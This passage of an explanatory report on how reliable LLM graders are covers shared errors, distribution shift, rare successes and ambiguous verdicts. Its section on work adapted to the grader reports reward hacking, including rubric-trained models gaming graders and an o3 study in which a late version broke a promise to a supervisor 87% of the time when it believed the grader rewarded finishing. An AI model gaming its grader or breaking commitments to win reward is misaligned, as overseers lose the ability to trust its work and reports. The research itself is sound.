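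All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But in a test where models chose the better of two responses, their votes also carried only about as much information as two independent votes.

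Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* describes a study of more than 350 models in which pairs of models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both got a benchmark question wrong. Some of this agreement is chance, since two models that each pick one of three wrong options at random will match a third of the time. Errors were most strongly correlated among the largest models.

A developer can also create shared blind spots by accident. When Chenyu Zhou trained the arithmetic model to satisfy its own grading, graders from other model families also passed its wrong answers more often. A Llama grader's false-pass rate rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma grader's from 76% to 92%. When Qwen, Llama and Gemma graders all had to agree, they still passed 55% of the wrong answers.

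### Self-preference

A model grading its own work is the extreme case of shared mistakes, because whatever led it to a wrong answer will probably also make that answer look right. Krumdick and colleagues found that graders wrongly passed their own answers more often than other models' answers, whatever kind of reference they had. The difference was largest when the grader had no reference or only its own answer as the reference. A human-written reference reduced both the difference and the overall error rates.

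A model might also favour its own work because it recognises its own style, but shared mistakes can explain much of the pattern without this. They would explain why Goel and colleagues found that graders favour similar models as well as themselves. Either cause could explain why the GDPval grader agreed less with experts on OpenAI's models. But the university-level proof graders barely favoured models from their own families, so the size of the effect varies a lot with the task.

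### Short answers by schoolchildren

Model graders also do badly on some work that they could easily do themselves. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored children's short written answers to ten school questions, each with a rubric. Each result measured agreement between the model's scores and human scores, using quadratic weighted kappa. The questions were presumably within most recent models' ability, but even the best systems agreed with human scorers less than human scorers agreed with each other. GPT-4 with carefully written instructions did worse than a baseline system from 2012.

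Hardy tested whether models did worse on questions that were hard for human scorers, as measured by lower agreement between two of them. The estimated effect was zero, and some of the questions that people scored most consistently were among the hardest for the models. Cong and colleagues similarly found that people and models have trouble with different summaries.

The result rules out the simple explanation that model graders fail wherever grading is hard for everyone. It doesn't contradict the link between solving and grading, which concerns what the model can do, not whether people agree. But an inability to answer the questions can't explain why models scored them badly, so there must be other causes.

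The evidence for a zero effect is also weak. With only ten questions, the 95% interval runs from −0.27 to 0.28 on the transformed scale Hardy used, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. Hardy advises readers to rely on the direction of the estimates, not their size. Many published studies of the same data left out some of the questions or used a different measure, and Hardy suspects the researchers were hiding poor results. If so, the 890 results make the models look better than they are.

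Other factors had clearer effects. Agreement was lower on reading questions, where a scorer has to interpret what a child meant, than on science questions. Larger models did slightly better. GPT-style models, which process text from left to right, agreed with people less than did models that use the context on both sides of each word, although differences between the model families make the cause uncertain. Hardy also blames the children's writing. Young children spell words by sound and invent approximations that a teacher understands at once but that look little like the text the models learned from.

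## What happens when a grader meets work unlike the work it was checked on?

Children's invented spellings are one example of work that looks little like a grader's training data. Developers run into the same problem whenever they measure a grader's agreement with human judges on a validation set and then use the grader on something else. This is out-of-distribution grading: the new work differs systematically from the validation set or from the examples the grader learned from, so the measured agreement may not hold. The work can differ in several ways:

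- The tasks are harder or of a new kind, such as research problems instead of Olympiad problems.
- Newer or stronger models wrote the answers, in different styles and with subtler mistakes.
- Models succeed much less often than they did on the validation set.
- A model trained or selected for high marks from the grader produced the work.

Hard tasks often combine several of these.

### A harder mix of tasks

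Suppose a grader gives the wrong verdict on 4% of easy items and 25% of hard ones. On an even mix, it is wrong 14.5% of the time (0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 25%). If 90% of the items are hard, it is wrong 22.9% of the time. A developer who validated the grader on a set with 90% easy items would have measured an error rate of 6.1%, about a quarter of the rate on the set with 90% hard items.

The grader is equally good in all of these cases, and only the mix of easy and hard items has changed. A developer who measures the grader's error rate separately on easy and hard items can predict its overall error rate for any mix, as long as the validation set contains enough hard items and they are hard in the same way as the new ones.

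Automatic filters have a similar weakness. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) studied a filter that withholds a model's answer when confidence in it is too low. The researchers set the threshold on an easier set of questions to keep errors below a chosen limit, then applied it to a harder set. Errors were several times the limit for two small models, but stayed close to it for a third model that was about equally accurate on both sets. Resetting the threshold with 25 labelled questions from the harder set brought errors back under control in every case, but the filter then let fewer answers through.

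*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) describes a checker that decides how much of a model's reasoning to accept. The researchers tuned it to a 5% error rate on arithmetic, but its error rate on school word problems was 14.8%. When they tuned it on word problems and tested it on arithmetic, the rate was close to the target. The checker is not a grader in the usual sense, but it relies on a small labelled set to predict errors elsewhere, as a developer with a validation set does.

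### New tasks, newer models and new styles

Graders that do well on one set of tasks may do badly on another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models as graders on three benchmarks, and a model's rank changed by as many as 14 places between benchmarks.

The gap between model graders and people also depends on the dataset. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the best grader on one dataset had a kappa of 0.75 with the human annotators, who had a kappa of 0.92 with each other. On a second dataset, the best grader's kappa with the annotators was 0.62, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.56. A developer who checked graders only on the second dataset would conclude that they are slightly better than people.

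Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, separated the effect of newer models from the effect of new questions. They trained three open models to grade pairs of answers to Olympiad-style maths questions. Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer by the same model, identified using known solutions rather than human judges. Some pairs came from older models, which solved 17–26% of the questions, and others from newer models, which solved 42–50%. A grader had to pick the correct answer in both possible orders, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table gives the results for the largest grader, built on Mistral-24B, on questions it had not trained on.

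| Grader's training | Accuracy on older models' answers | Accuracy on newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Older models' answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Newer models' answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The grader trained on older models' answers lost six points when tested on newer models' answers. A grader trained on the newer answers scored 71.1%, so those answers were not inherently much harder to judge. Every combination of model and training method did worse on the newer answers. The drop varied by subject, and the grader trained on older answers lost only one point on multiple-choice knowledge questions.

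New questions separately lowered the grader's score, from 76.9% on new answers to questions from its training to 71.4% on answers to new questions. These graders and the models they graded are now old, and a developer who only prompts a frontier model to grade has no such training set for new work to differ from. But prompted graders have also done worse when grading work from stronger or less familiar models, as the IMO-Bench grader did with Google's internal systems and the GDPval grader did with OpenAI's best models.

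In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), graders that detect harmful answers often did little better than chance on answers from different models and in different styles, though they had closely matched human judgments on their original test sets.

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, tested whether wording alone affects an automated grader's marks. They had Qwen 2.5 72B, an older open model, grade students' short science answers and then altered versions of the same answers. Paraphrasing made little difference, typos and scanning errors lowered agreement with the human marks, and replacing words with synonyms lowered it most. Some of the replacements changed an answer's meaning or broke its grammar, so the lower marks may sometimes have been fair.

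Agreement also depended on the marking scheme. Kappa was 0.51 when the model sorted answers into correct and incorrect, and 0.34 when it used five categories. A developer who has checked only a grader's pass/fail decisions therefore can't assume that its partial credit is as good.

### When good answers become rare

As the fire-safety example showed, a grader can overstate the pass rate on hard tasks even if its error rates don't change. Suppose a grader passes 95% of good work and 5% of bad work. If half the work is good, the grader passes 47.5% + 2.5% = 50%, which is the true rate, because the wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out. If only 2% of the work is good, the grader passes 1.9% + 4.9% = 6.8%. That is more than three times the true rate, and only 28% of the passes are real (1.9 / 6.8).

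This grader gives the right verdict 95% of the time in both cases, although its kappa falls from 0.90 to 0.41.

A Google DeepMind project had a similar result. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Gemini-based system on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. A model grader inside the system passed 212 answers. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them and found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, and the remaining 13 correctly answered the question he intended.

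If the system's answers to the other 488 problems were all wrong, its grader passed about 22% of all the wrong answers. That spared the mathematicians most of the reading, but an answer the grader passed was still much more likely to be wrong than right.

### Correcting the reported rate

If a developer knows the grader's error rates, they can work backwards from the reported rate to the true one:

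true rate = (reported rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

The true-pass rate is the share of good work that the grader passes. In the example, (6.8 − 5) / (95 − 5) gives the correct answer, 2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). Statisticians use it to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test.

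Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the success rate differs between the validation set and the new work, provided that the grader's error rates are the same on both. This condition often fails on hard tasks. Suppose the true success rate is 2% and the grader passes 95% of correct answers and 10% of bad ones, but the developer still uses the 5% pass rate for bad answers from the validation set. The grader passes 11.7% of all answers (1.9% + 9.8%), and the correction gives (11.7 − 5) / (95 − 5) = 7.4%, almost four times the true rate. If the true rate were 50%, the same mistake would give 52.8%, an error that hardly matters.

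A five-point change in the false-pass rate is small compared with the differences between real tasks. The fire-safety grader passed about 3% of the bad answers, while GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the bad university-level proofs.

So the developer has to measure the false-pass rate on the hard tasks themselves. Lee and colleagues calculate how to divide the human scoring between good and bad answers to get the most precise estimate. For a grader with low and equal error rates and a reported success rate of 6.8%, the best split is about 14 bad answers for every good one. Bad answers are plentiful on hard tasks, but a precise estimate still takes a lot of them. If experts read 200 bad answers and found that the grader had passed 20, its false-pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 14%. The corrected success rate could then be anywhere from 0% to about 7%.

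The experts would do better to grade a random sample themselves when the true success rate is below about 6% and the grader correctly judges 95% of good work and 95% of bad work. In that case, the formulas in Lee and colleagues' paper imply that the random sample gives a more precise estimate than the correction does with the same number of human scores.

### Why hard tasks have few human-scored examples

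If a model succeeds 2% of the time, experts have to read about 2,500 of its answers to find 50 good ones. Without good answers, nobody can measure how often the grader wrongly fails them. The mathematicians in Feng and colleagues' study read only the answers that the grader had passed, so we don't know how many correct solutions it rejected. Few people can judge such solutions, and Feng and colleagues note that even experts need a lot of time for each one.

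The usual ways of building datasets also remove hard items. Singh and colleagues collected 20 answers to each question from each model and kept a question for that model only if at least one answer was right and at least one was wrong. This left 36% of the maths questions for the weakest model, Gemma 2 9B. The questions removed for weak models were mostly hard ones, where all 20 answers were wrong, so the graders were trained and tested mainly on questions of medium difficulty.

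Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) had a similar difficulty when they compared the quality of different models' proofs in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*. They compared only correct proofs, and the weaker models had fewer of these, mostly for the easier problems.

A checking program for an unsolved problem is hard to test when nobody has a correct solution to try. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes trouble with an earlier benchmark of 50 open problems, each with its own checking program. In July 2026, the earlier benchmark's maintainers removed two problems because their programs might not recognise a correct solution reliably enough. The benchmark's makers also estimate that 10–40% of its problems can't be solved, because the mathematical object they ask for may not exist.

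### Combining a few human scores with many automated ones

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining a small set of human scores with a large set of automated ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for scientific data such as images of galaxies and measurements of proteins. For a success rate, its simplest form is:

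estimated rate = grader's pass rate on all the work + average of (human verdict − grader's verdict) on the human-scored sample

Suppose a grader passes 11.7% of the answers to hard questions when only 2% are good. Experts score a random sample of the same answers, and on average the grader's pass rate on that sample is 9.7 percentage points higher than theirs. Subtracting this difference from 11.7% gives an estimate of 2%. The developer doesn't need to know the grader's error rates or assume that they stayed the same. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this method gives valid confidence intervals whatever model supplies the automated scores.

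But the human-scored sample has to come from the tasks being measured. Suppose the developer instead uses the old validation set, where half the answers were good and the grader's errors cancelled out. The average difference there is zero, so the estimate stays at 11.7%. Lee and colleagues show that this method is biased when the success rate has changed, even if the grader's error rates haven't. The correction formula is unbiased in that case.

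The simplest form can also be less precise than the human scores alone, because a bad grader adds noise. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by giving the automated scores a weight chosen from the data, which shrinks towards zero when the grader is little help.

On hard tasks, automated scores will usually get a low weight. With unlimited automated scores and the best weight, a grader that correctly judges 95% of good answers and 95% of bad ones would make the confidence interval 56% narrower than human scores alone if the success rate were 50%. If the success rate were 2%, the interval would be only 13% narrower, or 7% narrower if the grader passed 10% of bad answers instead of 5%. Experts would therefore have to score nearly as many hard answers as they would without a grader.

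The method protected against a biased grader in a test reported in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). The grader's pass rate on the benchmark was wrong by about 13 points, but the method's intervals still contained the true value as often as they should. At the 90% level, they were also 16–20% narrower than intervals based on human scores alone.

### Work that has adapted to the grader

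Choosing between attempts can be enough to shift the work towards whatever the grader passes. Suppose a model that succeeds 2% of the time makes up to 16 attempts at each task and submits the first one that passes the grader with the 10% false-pass rate. If the attempts are independent, it finds one that passes on 86% of tasks, but the submitted work is good on only 14% of tasks. Both rates are higher than with a single attempt, but the difference between them has grown from 10 points to 72.

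Training a model on a grader's marks is a stronger form of selection. The classic measurement of this is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Reward models are graders trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, and their marks are then used to train other models. Human comparisons were too expensive for the experiment, so one large "gold" reward model stood in for the human judges. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model to score highly on a proxy.

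The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. When the optimisation consisted of picking the best of many answers, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of difference between probability distributions. The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to its starting value at d = α / β. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to experiments with up to 1,000 answers to choose from, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A larger language model did not overoptimise noticeably more than a smaller one.

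The fall in the gold score means that the grader's errors changed as the work changed, because the optimised answers are of a kind on which the grader was never accurate. A grader that is always a little generous can't cause the fall. As *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, a fixed bias moves all the marks by the same amount, so it can't make true quality fall while the grader's score rises. Simple random errors can't explain it either. If a grader's errors vary as much as true quality does, about half of each gain in the mark is luck, but the other half is still a real improvement.

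This experiment used language models from the GPT-3 era, and no person judged the results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that later work found the same rise and fall with a method that trains directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show the effect with recent graders. They trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and science questions, using marks from a model grader with a rubric. A panel of three frontier models, which agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, marked the answers separately. With a weak grader, the training marks rose sharply, but the panel's marks improved much less and then levelled off. On medical questions, among the rubric criteria that the grader newly credited at each stage of training,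 the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%.

With a stronger grader, this share stayed between 15% and 21%. But the rubric was still a problem, because frontier models preferred the trained model's answers when marking with it and the original model's when marking without it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same problem in medical consultations, where training raised the answers' coverage of relevant material by 5 points but lowered their appropriateness by 28 points, to less than half its original level. A model trained this way will look better to any grader that uses the same rubric, however capable the grader is.

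A model may also learn a general tendency to seek whatever the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this at Apollo Research and OpenAI with versions of o3 from an early and a late stage of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave the copies coding tasks that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

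| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. It also sided more with the grader in coding tests about harmless style choices, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. The beliefs were artificial, and these were not the versions that OpenAI released.

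The result matters for validation because the two kinds of model behave the same whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. A grader may therefore do well on a validation set that contains only such cases and still mislead the developer on cases where it rewards something else.

### Human judges on unfamiliar work

When success is rare, a small rate of false passes can also distort a human judge's results. If 2% of the work is good, an expert who passes 95% of good work and 1% of bad work would report a success rate of 2.9%, and about a third of the passes would be wrong.

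People also do worse outside their own field. Most of the mathematicians who first sorted the Erdős answers were not experts in the relevant areas. Feng and colleagues accepted that their judgments might be noisier to narrow the pool quickly. Specialists then examined the 27 remaining candidates. The count of new solutions later dropped from nine to five as the team searched the literature and consulted outside experts, mostly because other mathematicians had already solved the problems.

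Sometimes people and model graders struggle with the same items. Harder questions then lower agreement among people and between models and people, without widening the gap between the two. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) had people and models label texts on 14 questions about legal philosophy. On the five questions where people agreed with each other most (76–81% of the time), models agreed with people 75–79% of the time. On the two where people agreed least (51% and 53%), models agreed with people 48% and 54% of the time. The items that people and models found hard overlapped much less in the summary ratings that Cong and colleagues analysed.

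Human experts do have one advantage, since they can recognise an unfamiliar problem and ask a colleague. Deng and colleagues tried to give a model grader a similar option by running it ten times on each answer and leaving the answer to a person if too few runs agreed. With two categories, accuracy rose from 77% to 81% as the share of answers that the model graded fell from 98% to 86%. With five categories, accuracy rose from 59% to 64%, but the model graded only 54% of the answers. Repeated runs catch inconsistent grading, but not mistakes that the grader makes every time.

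How well people judge work optimised to please them is less clear. Reward models learn from human choices, so a model trained on their marks could also learn to exploit people's mistakes. None of the training experiments described here had human judges mark the optimised answers, so they can't show whether an expert would notice the fall in quality that the stronger models detected.

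## What happens when the correct verdict is unclear?

A proof with a subtle error is hard to judge, but it is wrong whether or not anyone notices. Some work has no correct verdict to find. An ambiguous resolution is a task outcome to which the stated criteria give no single verdict, so two careful judges can reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. This can happen for several reasons:

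- The task leaves something out, such as which ranking decides what counts as the "top" AI model.
- The task has several good answers, but the answer key contains only one, as in the hospital case from BusinessCaseBench.
- The work is partly right, and no rule covers how much that is worth.
- The rubric has rules for the usual cases but not for this one.
- Experts apply the same criteria and still disagree about quality.

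A task writer can prevent most of these problems by adding rules, but rules can't remove a real disagreement about what good work is.

### How forecasters decide what happened

Forecasting websites and prediction markets, where traders bet on future events, constantly face this problem. They post questions such as whether a law will pass by a certain date, and someone later has to decide whether the answer was yes or no, which forecasters call resolving the question. If neither answer is justified, the website can annul the question.

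*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a question that nobody could resolve from its rules. Kalshi, a US prediction market, asked whether a Claude model would be the "top-ranked AI model" at 10 a.m. on April 30, 2026, but did not specify a ranking. Rankings can differ, so the result depended on which one Kalshi's staff chose.

An ordinary word can also make the correct verdict unclear. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a question on the prediction market Polymarket about whether President Zelenskyy of Ukraine would wear a suit before July 2025. The question drew over $200 million in trading. Zelenskyy went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Everyone could see what he wore, but traders disagreed about whether it was a suit. Polymarket sends such disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency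 called UMA, and they decided the answer was "no".

Wen and colleagues had five models resolve 259 disputed Polymarket questions, using only information from before the vote. The top three models matched the final vote on 88–90% of the questions, and GPT-4o matched it on 78%. Each question had only one vote, so nobody knows how often a second vote would have gone the same way, and the results don't show how the models compare with people. The voters were also not experts, and some traders accused them of deciding the Zelenskyy question unfairly.

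Many of the disputes were probably not about ambiguous wording. When models saw only a question's rules, they predicted whether it would lead to a dispute about as well as guessing, with 40–57% accuracy against 50% for chance. Wen and colleagues conclude that most disputes come from changing facts, conflicting reports and slow official confirmation. Later evidence can often settle such disputes.

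The best test of how models handle unanswerable questions comes from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the forecasting company FutureSearch. AI agents wrote 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and later resolved them. Three Gemini 3 Pro agents researched each question, and Claude Opus 4.5 also researched it if they disagreed. An expert forecaster then resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand.

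The agents were wrong on 4 of the 100 questions. The expert annulled 3 questions, and the agents had annulled only 1 of those, so they got 2 of the 3 unanswerable questions wrong but only 2 of the other 97. Three questions are very few, but the agents also rarely annulled questions in the full set. They annulled 5 of 1,499, or 0.3%, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none.

One question was whether a US government department would list new road-safety grants on its website between October 15 and December 31. Gemini 3 Pro saw a "last updated" date in that period on the current page and gave an answer. Depending on its instructions, Opus 4.5 either recognised that it couldn't check the question from the current page or found archived copies.

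### Sixty versions of a model grader

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, studied how model graders behave on items where they disagree. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. Ten models, given the reference answers, then marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Each model used three prompts of different lengths and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 grader versions.

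| Items | Number | Accuracy | Share of errors that were false passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 versions agreed | 429 | 100% | no errors |
| At least 90% agreed, but not all | 124 | 96.5% | 29% |
| Fewer than 90% agreed ("ambiguous") | 47 | 64.4% | 78% |
| All items | 600 | 96.5% | 68% |

The ambiguous items were 8% of the total but produced 79% of the errors. The drop in accuracy from 96.5% to 64.4% is less informative than it looks, because the researchers used the graders' own verdicts to define the groups. When at least 90% of the versions agreed on a verdict, the researchers treated that verdict as correct, so accuracy in those groups could not fall below 90%. A mistake that all 60 versions shared would count as correct. The researchers determined the correct verdict by hand only for the 47 ambiguous items.

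The label also means that graders disagreed, which can happen even when the criteria allow only one verdict. Some of the 47 answers may have been clearly wrong in a way that many models missed.

The 78% figure is the share of errors that were false passes, not the false-pass rate. It is high partly because most of the ambiguous answers were wrong. Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors imply that at least 31 of the 47 were wrong. A grader that failed all 47 without reading them would have been right at least 66% of the time, slightly more often than the average version.

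Longer prompts raised accuracy on the ambiguous items only from 61.8% to 66.3%, and reasoning effort made almost no difference (64.2% at the default level and 64.5% at the low one). The choice of model mattered far more, with accuracy ranging from 34% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which passed almost everything, to 81% for the open model gpt-oss-120b. Two versions of the grader that differed only in the model disagreed on 36.5% of the ambiguous items. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favoured the answers because another Google model wrote them, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest.

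A separate part of the study avoids the circular definition. Groups of 10 to 15 people and the models rated the same sentences for sentiment or toxicity on a scale from 1 to 7. People agreed with each other less about toxicity, and the models' toxicity ratings also differed more from the human average, by 0.61 points compared with 0.37 for sentiment. Part of that difference may be noise in the human averages.

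### A gap in the bar-exam rules

In the study of judge designs, the graders disagreed about the unclear cases. Automated graders can also agree with each other on a case that divides experts. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 essay answers to questions in the style of the Thai bar exam. They all had the question, the official answer and the official marking rules.

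The marking rules give marks out of 10 for the conclusion and the reasoning together. A correct conclusion earns 0–1 marks if the reasoning is unusable, 5–6 if it is acceptable and 7–8 if it is good. The rules don't cover a correct conclusion whose reasoning omits the decisive section of the law. This happened in three of the 15 answers, which reached the right conclusion about a company director's authority but cited only the general rule and not the exception that protects people who act in good faith.

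| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

All six noticed the omission. Examiner A thought it made the reasoning unusable, but examiners B and C thought the reasoning was still good.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of judges. On all 15 answers, alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the three models in the table. Without the three answers that the rules didn't cover, it was 0.73 among the examiners and 0.79 among the models. A developer who saw only the figures for all 15 answers might conclude that the models were more reliable than the examiners, but most of the difference came from those three answers.

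Of the 26 models, 22 gave the three disputed answers an average of at least 5, closer to the two generous examiners than to the strict one, examiner A. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near examiner A, with an average of 2.3, but it gave one of the three answers 5.5. The pattern held for large and small models from many companies.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues consider both readings of the rules legitimate. They point out that choosing a grader for its agreement with a group of experts will favour the majority's reading. But only one examiner used the strict reading, so the study can't show whether a third of Thai examiners would use it or hardly any would.

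### Partly correct answers and middle marks

The disputed bar-exam answers were partly correct, and weaker graders handled such answers badly in different ways. GPT-5.4 Mini gave all three between 7.5 and 8 because their conclusions were right, although its comments described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, leaving no score for answers in between. The IMO-Bench grader and the experts also disagreed most about partial credit.

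Pass-or-fail grading needs a rule for incomplete work. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompt told graders to fail an answer if any required part was wrong or missing. Across all 600 items, it reduced the share of grading errors that were false passes from 81% to 52%. Accuracy hardly changed on average, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 98.1% to 93.7% because it started to fail correct answers. The prompt also told graders to check the reasoning, so the rule about missing parts may not have caused these changes.

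On a finer scale, automated graders tend to avoid extreme marks. In a study described in the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (May 2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology essays from three British universities. They agreed with the human markers on degree class 63% of the time at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. Every model gave several points less to essays that people had marked at 75 out of 100, and several points more to essays that people had marked at 50.

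The researchers link the differences between universities to the spread of marks, which was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan. A grader that gives everything a middling mark will do well when most essays are middling. The models also gave higher marks for length, wide vocabulary and complex sentences, and their marks were much closer to each other's than to the human marks.

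A second human marker would show some of the same pull toward the middle. Suppose two markers have the same average mark, 62, and the same spread, with a correlation of 0.7 between their marks. If one gives an essay 75, the other will on average give it 62 + 0.7 × 13, or about 71, because the first marker was generous with some of the essays given 75. The study compared the models with only one official mark for each essay, so it can't show how much of the pull is specific to models.

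On hard tasks, a grader with this habit would overrate the many poor attempts and underrate the few excellent ones.

### Separating grader error from ambiguity

The share of ambiguous items, like the mix of easy and hard items, can change the grader gap even if the grader stays the same. Suppose that on clear items, two human judges agree 98% of the time, and the grader agrees with a human judge equally often. On ambiguous items, two human judges agree 75% of the time, and the grader agrees with a human judge 62% of the time.

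| | 20% of items ambiguous | 60% of items ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Two human judges agree | 93.4% | 84.2% |
| Grader and a human judge agree | 90.8% | 76.4% |
| Grader gap | 2.6 points | 7.8 points |

For example, 0.4 × 98 + 0.6 × 62 = 76.4. The gap triples because the share of ambiguous items triples. A developer who found a larger gap on hard tasks might blame the difficulty of the work when vague criteria caused it.

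In this example, when 60% of the items are ambiguous, the grader disagrees with a human judge on 23.6% of items, and a second human judge would disagree with the first on 15.8%. So most of the grader's disagreement with people isn't a sign that it is worse than them.

This still doesn't show how many of the grader's verdicts are mistakes. If experts split in the same proportions on every ambiguous item, 75% agreement between them means that about 85% favour one verdict and 15% the other (0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.75). As in the GDPval example, the best possible grader would side with the majority, so it would agree with a random expert 85% of the time. The grader in the example reaches 62%, so about 23 of its 38 percentage points of disagreement are avoidable. To make this calculation for real items, a developer needs verdicts from several experts on each one, because experts can be as inconsistent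 as the maintainers in METR's study.

Reading the disputed cases also helps. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes a Kalshi question about whether "Star" would appear on a Taylor Swift album. The question's title is ambiguous, but the rules made clear that "Star" meant a word in the lyrics. One model mistakenly decided that it meant a performer called Star and answered no.

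In other cases, the evidence doesn't settle the answer. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) reports that a model with internet access resolved over 95% of questions correctly. About half of the discrepancies came from contradictory sources that left the answer unclear even to the researchers. Counting these as errors would roughly double the model's error rate.

### Clearer criteria and more judges

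Writing better criteria is the response that takes the least effort, because it happens before anyone does the work. Bosse and colleagues had agents check each proposed question for ambiguity and for whether another agent could resolve it. Only 1,499 of 14,073 questions passed these and other checks. Even so, outside forecasters judged 12 of a sample of 149 ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Two of the three questions the expert annulled relied on sources that didn't publish the necessary data, and a US government shutdown had stopped data collection for the third.

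If developers keep only questions with undisputed answers, the benchmark's score will be more reliable but cover a narrower range of work. A new grading rule can increase agreement without improving the verdicts. For example, the Thai Bar Council could cap the mark for any answer that omits the decisive section. Examiners would then agree more often, but examiners B and C might still think the mark unfair.

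Using several experts reduces the influence of any one person's view. If 85% of experts favour one verdict, a single expert will give it 85% of the time, and a majority of three will give it about 94% of the time, at three times the cost. An average mark can hide a disagreement. The three examiners' marks for the first disputed bar-exam answer averaged 5.3, which none of them thought it deserved, so developers should keep the individual marks too.

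Combining several models is cheaper but less effective, because the models often make the same mistakes. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, averaging the sentiment and toxicity ratings of three different models reduced bias by 35–37%. Kota had three older models resolve 1,189 Kalshi questions from the same search results. Each was right 81–82% of the time, and their majority verdict was right 82.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority verdict would have been right about 91% of the time.

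### Letting the grader refer cases to people

A grader can also leave unclear cases to a person, as Deng and colleagues' grader did when its repeated runs disagreed. Kota used two warning signs, disagreement between the models and low stated confidence:

| Models' verdicts | Questions | Accuracy of majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed, with high confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
| All agreed, with lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
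| Two against one | 211 | 57.8% |

A market that let the models resolve only the 563 questions in the top row would make about 12 errors and send the other 53% to people. The threshold for high confidence was the median of these same questions, so accuracy on new questions might be lower. Many of the errors came from missing evidence rather than ambiguity. For example, all three models answered that an actor had not hosted a television show because none of their search results mentioned it.

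Having the models discuss their answers did not help. Accuracy was 76% with discussion, and Kota blames confident models for persuading others to give up correct answers. But only 88 verdicts changed after the discussion, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, and a net loss of two is far too small to explain a drop of about seven points. The models' answers were already less accurate before the discussion began.

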